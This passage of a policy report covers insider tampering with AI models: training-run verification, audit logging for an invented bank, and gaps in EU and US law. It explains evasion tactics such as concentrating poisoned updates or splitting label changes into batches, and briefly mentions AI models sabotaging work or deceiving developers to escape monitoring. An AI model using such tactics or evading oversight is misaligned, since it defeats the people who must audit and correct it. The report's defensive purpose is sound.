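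*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that checks a training run while it is in progress. For every update, the system adds a signed entry to an append-only log, including hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after. It then replays a random 1% of the updates. The fingerprints link each update to the next, so an insider can't easily alter the parameters between updates.

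If she feeds undeclared data into *k* updates, the chance that the system replays at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^*k*

If an insider spreads 250 poisoned documents over 250 updates, the chance of detection is 92%. Packing them all into five updates would lower it to 5%, though such brief exposure might not plant a lasting backdoor. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at harmful levels of poisoning, but they spread their attacks evenly through training.

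The fast version also relies on a deliberately scrambled program to sign the entries, and assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate that program. No proof supports this engineering assumption, and an employee with full control of the machine would have plenty of time to test it.

### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Trusted hardware moves the signing key out of the administrator's reach. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, and an auditor can trace the signature to the manufacturer. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that ran less than 10% slower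 under such protection.

A measurement taken at launch does not cover the data the software reads later. *PAL*M* (2026) extends attestation to datasets and training with incremental multiset hashes, which a program can update as it processes the data. These hashes ignore the order of the examples, so on their own they would not expose an insider who had rearranged the data.

Older GPUs lack this protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system that works without it by keeping the random numbers, the model's state and the checking code in a protected processor. An unprotected GPU does the heavy calculations, and the processor checks a random selection of them by repeating them. The system is designed for differentially private training, in which an insider could otherwise secretly reduce the noise that protects customers.

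The hardware may be compromised. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all the guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. *Atlas* does not protect against physical attacks, although cloud staff and platform administrators may have physical access to the servers.

A trainer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a declared calculation ran on particular parameters and data, without anyone having to trust a chip manufacturer. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the parameters and data without revealing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing one is slow. With *VeriLoRA* (2025), proving one step of adapter fine-tuning on a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters took two to four minutes, about a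 thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about two to four weeks.

This is still an advance on a 2024 system, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a far smaller image model, although it covered all the parameters and not just an adapter. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to XGBoost, which builds models out of decision trees and suits tabular data such as payment records.

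Proving how a model was trained takes a lot of computation, so Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove a test result instead. The trainer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses the test examples, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Because she commits first, she can't adjust the model to the test. But the proof doesn't show how she trained the model, and this test, like others, would miss a rare trigger.

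| Method | Models tested | Reported cost | Main assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters; memorisation also measured on models up to 1 billion | 1.3% of the training cost, plus any retraining | The auditor can see the data, code and parameters |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 and 117 million parameters | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and a full audit run 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as normal training | At least one auditor is honest |
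| Liu and Sharma | 100 million to 2 billion parameters | At most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory, on two GPUs | The trainer can't defeat the signing program |
| *VeriLoRA* | 3 to 13 billion parameters, training only an adapter | About 1,000 times the training step | Standard cryptography |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds for the operations measured, on 512 tokens | Covers a test score, not the training |

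Zero-knowledge proofs hide the model from the auditor, which is seldom worth a thousandfold overhead inside one company. They make more sense for regulators and customers. The bank's own fraud model is probably much smaller than these language models, so the bank could repeat the whole training run on machines that the first team doesn't control.

Even a perfect match would not prove that the declared data is correct. If the 850 false labels are already in the dataset when the bank hashes it, an auditor who repeats the training will get the same corrupted model.

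### What the bank should log and who should hold the log

Besides the steps in the release table, the bank should log every grant of access, emergency override, rejected change and deletion. It should also log abandoned training runs and repeated tests, because otherwise a researcher can report only the most convenient result. When an AI agent makes a change, the log entry should name the person who instructed the agent.

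A hash chain shows whether somebody removed an entry, but not whether somebody failed to make one. The bank therefore needs a separate program that compares the running system with the last approved entry. If the live threshold is 0.95 and the log's latest value is 0.90, somebody changed the threshold without logging it. The program should run at unpredictable times. If an insider raises the threshold for eight hours every day and then restores it, one check a day at a random time has a one-in-three chance of catching her on any given day and a 98% chance of catching her within ten days.

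Many employees can safely read the log of changes to code and settings, and some may notice a problem. The auditor's queries should stay private so insiders can't plan around them. Nobody who can change the system should be able to delete log entries. The security company Fluid Attacks says nobody can delete its change history, even with several people's approval. The bank should keep its records for as long as it uses any model that descends from the recorded data or parameters, since an old backdoor may survive several retrainings.

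Permanent logs conflict with customers' requests to delete their data. A bank can reduce the conflict by keeping the payments outside the log and storing only hashes inside it. If the dataset's hash comes from a Merkle tree, the bank can delete one payment, keep that payment's hash, and still verify all the others. The bank should hash each payment together with a secret random number, or somebody could guess the payment by trying likely amounts and dates.

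### Choosing what to check

Suppose the bank makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 40 affect thresholds, exemption lists, loss weights or existing labels, and its auditor has time to examine 90. If she picks all 90 at random, each malicious change has a 9% chance of being examined. If she examines all 40 sensitive changes and a random 50 of the rest, she is certain to examine any malicious change that is sensitive and has a 5% chance of examining any other. Without the random sample, insiders would learn which changes nobody examines. With the random sample, someone who made one malicious change a month outside the sensitive group would have a 47% chance of having at least one examined within a year.

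An auditor can examine a change and still miss the problem, as the experiment with sabotaged safety projects showed. An insider can also split 850 label changes into 85 batches of ten, each of which looks routine. The auditor should therefore add up changes by account and by merchant over several months, as well as examine each one. She should draw her sample only after the month's entries are final, for the same reason that Liang and colleagues make the trainer commit to a model before the auditor picks the test.

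### Keeping auditors independent

An auditor should have her own read access to the log, because if the platform team extracts the entries for her, an insider on that team can leave some out. She should check the log against the hashes stored outside the bank and run her own test code. She should have no power to change the model, since an auditor is also an insider.

The auditor's job must not depend on the people she audits. A committee of the board could appoint her, set her budget and receive her findings, so that the head of the fraud team can't end an awkward investigation by cutting its staff. The bank could test her work by having somebody outside the audit team plant a few harmless changes.

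Outside auditors are more independent, but most of these methods require them to see confidential data and parameters. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests third-party verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, which would also make it harder for a dishonest auditor to steal the model.

Storing the log's hashes outside the bank offers some protection even against its chief executive. She could order her staff to rewrite last month's entries, but the new hashes would not match the outside copies. If she ordered them to stop logging, the hourly hashes would stop arriving, which would alert the outside auditor.

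## What do laws, standards and company policies require?

The law requires few of the controls and records described so far. Ordinary criminal or contract law can apply to an insider who tampers with a model, as it did to Wang and Tian. AI laws place duties on the company that makes the system, and most of those duties apply only to uses that lawmakers consider risky or to the largest models. Almost none of them apply to the invented bank's fraud model.

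### Article 15 and "third parties"

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy, such as a bank's loan-approval model, but the Act expressly excludes systems used to detect financial fraud.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". This wording may not cover an employee who tampers with a training file she is allowed to edit, because she is not normally a third party to her own company and she exploits no vulnerability. *Recital 76*, which explains the purpose of the Act's cybersecurity rules, also refers to "malicious third parties".

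The rest of the article requires measures against data poisoning and against tampering with pre-trained components "where appropriate", but does not specify who the attacker is. A court could apply this requirement to employees, or decide that the earlier reference to third parties limits it. The provider of a high-risk system must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If an insider moved a loan model's threshold so far that the declared figure became false, the company might be in breach whether or not the insider counts as a third party.

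Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after it goes into use trains on its own biased outputs. That describes the bank's habit of labelling every released payment as legitimate unless a customer complains. The provision fits a dishonest reviewer less well, because her false verdicts are not outputs of the model.

No company has to comply with Article 15 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

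### The EU code for the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and the strictest apply to models that could cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers can comply with these rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

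The Act itself is binding, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce its rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the office can request documents, examine models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million.

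The code deals with insiders in more detail than any of the laws. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The code's definition of insider threats covers senior management as well as disgruntled employees. Signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, "read or write access" to unreleased parameters. They must also review at least every six months who can reach the parameters through an interface, limit how many people can bypass the interface's protections, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. They must carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check whether these measures work.

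Most of these measures protect parameters, and many are aimed at theft. The security commitment covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", which doesn't obviously include an engineer who misuses access she was properly given. An appendix lists sabotage of training as a danger but names only one measure against it, "checking training data for indications of tampering". That check would not find an altered loss function, a changed learning rate or a rearranged order of examples. It would probably also miss the lists of numbers that passed a preference for owls from one model to another.

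A signatory must do more than run that one check. It must achieve its security goal, and before putting the model on the market, it must report its measures to the AI Office. If it departs from a listed measure, it must justify the alternative. The code suggests RAND's study as one yardstick, although that study left tampering out of its scope.

The security commitment doesn't apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but less sense for tampering, because customers may depend on a mediocre model as heavily as on a leading one.

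### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects. One is protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025). The words "modification" and "internal" cover insider tampering much more clearly than Article 15 does.

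Still, they cover only the parameters. SB 53 also doesn't define "unreleased". The term probably includes the parameters of a model that customers can use online but can't download, though a developer might argue that such a model has been released.

The larger weakness is that SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach but sets no minimum standard for it, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out. Because developers must comply with whatever they publish, a vague promise is legally safer than a precise one. A company that promises two-person approval for every parameter change breaks the law if someone skips the approval, but one that promises "appropriate controls" may not.

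Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised modification of parameters counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an engineer plants a backdoor and her colleagues remove it before anyone triggers it, the company can keep the incident private unless it fits another of the act's categories, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

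Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest of the large developers. The amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, although a contractor who labels data or tests models may be the first to notice tampering.

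New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text is substantially identical to California's, so it mainly adds another state that can enforce the same duties. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. A pre-passage version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, repeats California's phrase about "internal or external parties". According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, but only Illinois requires an independent audit.

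According to Wilson Sonsini, large developers in Illinois will have to hire an auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large. The auditor must be independent and experienced and must receive all the necessary material, according to DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the requirement to publish the framework also starts in January 2028.

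An audit could make the published framework much more useful, because an outsider can check whether the promised approvals happened. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework must cover how the developer makes sure it is "actually implemented". But the auditor judges compliance with the law's framework requirements, which barely specify how strong the protection has to be. The auditor could probably object if a company ignored its own limit of 20 people with write access, but not if the company had set the limit at 2,000 and kept to it.

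The Illinois and New York acts also do not let private individuals sue under them, so a customer harmed by a tampered model would have to rely on other laws. Audits may spread to other places. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would license organisations to audit large developers and a Virginia law that orders officials to study the idea.

### What stands in place of SR 11-7

The invented bank is too small a developer for the state laws to apply, but US regulators publish guidance on how banks should manage their models. For fifteen years the main text was a letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators jointly replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

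The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the old guidance applied to all banks. The new guidance keeps the main elements of the old, including validation, monitoring and an inventory of models. It covers ordinary machine learning but explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, so it applies to the bank's fraud model but not to an AI agent that edits the model's training code. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for public comments on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

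The guidance is not binding either. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, as saying it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". According to KPMG, supervisors will criticise a bank only if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of another law. U.S. Bank's caps on alerts would still meet that test, because they broke the law on money laundering. It is less clear that supervisors would step in if a manager quietly raised a fraud threshold, since that might only cost her bank money.

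### Voluntary guidance on data and security

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies published guidance on securing the data that AI systems use. It recommends that organisations track where data came from and use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. Hashes and signatures would not stop the data engineer who prepares a dataset from altering it before it is signed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has been working on two broader aids. Its control overlays adapt an existing catalogue of security controls to AI, and its cyber profile adapts a general framework for managing cybersecurity.

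The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is also voluntary. The government intends it as the basis for an international standard from ETSI, a European standards body. Companies sometimes write such voluntary standards into contracts, which makes them binding on the supplier.

### What AI companies promise

Anthropic protects its more dangerous models under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In its February 2026 risk report, as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of that standard, explaining that stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". That exclusion probably doesn't cover a disgruntled intern with ordinary skills, so Anthropic may still have defences against some of its own staff.

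The proposal attributes the same admission to "leading developers" in general, but it quotes only Anthropic in support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may be better protected, or they may not have published a similar statement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards to withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)" as well as misaligned models. This requirement is a goal and doesn't show which insiders the company could actually stop.

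The companies write more about sabotage by AI models than about sabotage by people. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 includes a threshold for models that have "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". Google DeepMind's framework describes possible precautions for internal use where there is a "significant risk of the model undermining human control". Some of these precautions, such as monitoring changes to code, should also catch sabotage by people. But a monitor tuned to the behavior of a language model may miss an employee who makes one small change a month.

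Anthropic also trains models to act as saboteurs and checks whether its monitoring catches them. The EU code doesn't define "personnel integrity testing", but the term might include a similar test of the controls on employees.

These policies are voluntary, but SB 53 can make parts of them binding. Once a large developer puts a promise about insiders into its published framework, it must keep that promise. It also may not make materially false statements about whether it does, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer can change the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

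### A proposal to report on insiders in confidence

The state laws and the EU code let developers decide most of what they report about models used in-house. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published in April 2026, proposes a common format. Developers would make separate arguments about misbehaving AI models and malicious insiders, each with evidence on means, motive and opportunity. They would update the report within 14 days if new facts undermined their arguments, and at least every three months otherwise.

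| Factor | What developers would report about insiders |
|---|---|
| Means | How much more help an internal model gives with biological, chemical or cyber attacks than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Background checks for high-risk jobs, breaches of security rules (malicious or not), how the company handles worrying behaviour, and how many people it has flagged |
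| Opportunity | How many people can query, fine-tune or copy each model, how many can use versions without safety filters, what the company logs, which actions need several people's approval, and the results of simulated insider attacks |

The evidence on means has little to do with tampering, because a researcher can change a loss weight from 81 to 18 without help from a powerful model. The proposal's general standard, whether internal use adds risk beyond what public models already create, also suits misuse better than tampering. An outsider with a public chatbot has no access to the company's training code, so public models provide no useful baseline for the risk of tampering.

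The evidence on opportunity would be much more informative, because it would include the number of people at each level of access, which no company has to publish. That number is the *n* in the earlier calculation of how likely a group is to contain a malicious member. The proposal's breakdown separates people who can query a model, fine-tune it or reach its parameters, but it has no category for people who can write to the training data. The proposal also treats an update to a system prompt as a minor change that doesn't by itself require a new report, so a change like the ones at xAI might appear only in the next quarterly report, if at all.

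Under the proposal, developers would send regulators the evidence on insiders in a confidential annex, because a public description of who gets vetted, what the monitoring looks for and which approvals are needed would show an insider how to avoid getting caught. For the same reason, as the proposal points out, companies seldom publish the results of tests in which they hire people to break into their systems. California already has a confidential channel through which large developers send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Only staff with a specific need may see the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through records requests.

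If the reports were secret, researchers and journalists couldn't compare companies or point out weak controls. Oversight would depend entirely on officials who may have little experience of training large models, and according to the proposal itself, reporting is only as useful as regulators' ability to assess it. A compromise would be to keep the monitoring methods secret but publish the rough number of people with write access, since an insider would learn little from that number.

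### Where the gaps are

The table compares the texts that address particular parts of a system. "Not named" means the text has no specific measure for that part, although a general duty may still apply.

| Text and status in December 2026 | Training data | Code and settings | Parameters | Thresholds | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act: adopted, but companies need not comply before December 2027 | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate | Not named | Pre-trained components used in training | Only through declared accuracy | Only feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
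| EU code: voluntary, linked to binding rules | Check for signs of tampering | Only software with access to the parameters | Background checks, limits on access, register of copies | Risk levels for releasing a model | Awareness training and integrity tests for staff |
| California SB 53 (in force), New York RAISE Act (from January 2027), Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Not named | Not named | Developer describes how it protects unreleased weights | Developer describes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Not named |
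| *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*: a proposal | Not named for insiders | Code review, mainly of changes by AI models | Number of people with access, approval of changes | AI's role in release decisions | Vetting, rule violations, channels for staff under pressure |

These texts cover parameters best, probably because lawmakers and security specialists were first concerned with theft. They cover training code worst, even though a two-character edit to a settings file can do as much damage as thousands of false labels. Most of the thresholds in the table are for releasing a model. None of the texts requires a second person to approve a change to the score at which a system blocks a payment or raises an alert.

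The American state laws and the EU code also leave out smaller systems. At a hospital or a medium-sized bank, three people may build, test and run a model that affects thousands of patients or customers. Article 15 will eventually cover some of these systems, but only if their use is on the high-risk list.

The reporting rules also reveal little about how common insider tampering is. The EU code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody was hurt, but a covert edit by an authorised employee may not count as one. From 2027, California will publish yearly totals of the incidents its officials have reviewed. Most tampering that injures nobody doesn't have to be reported to those officials, so a low total will be weak evidence that insiders rarely tamper.
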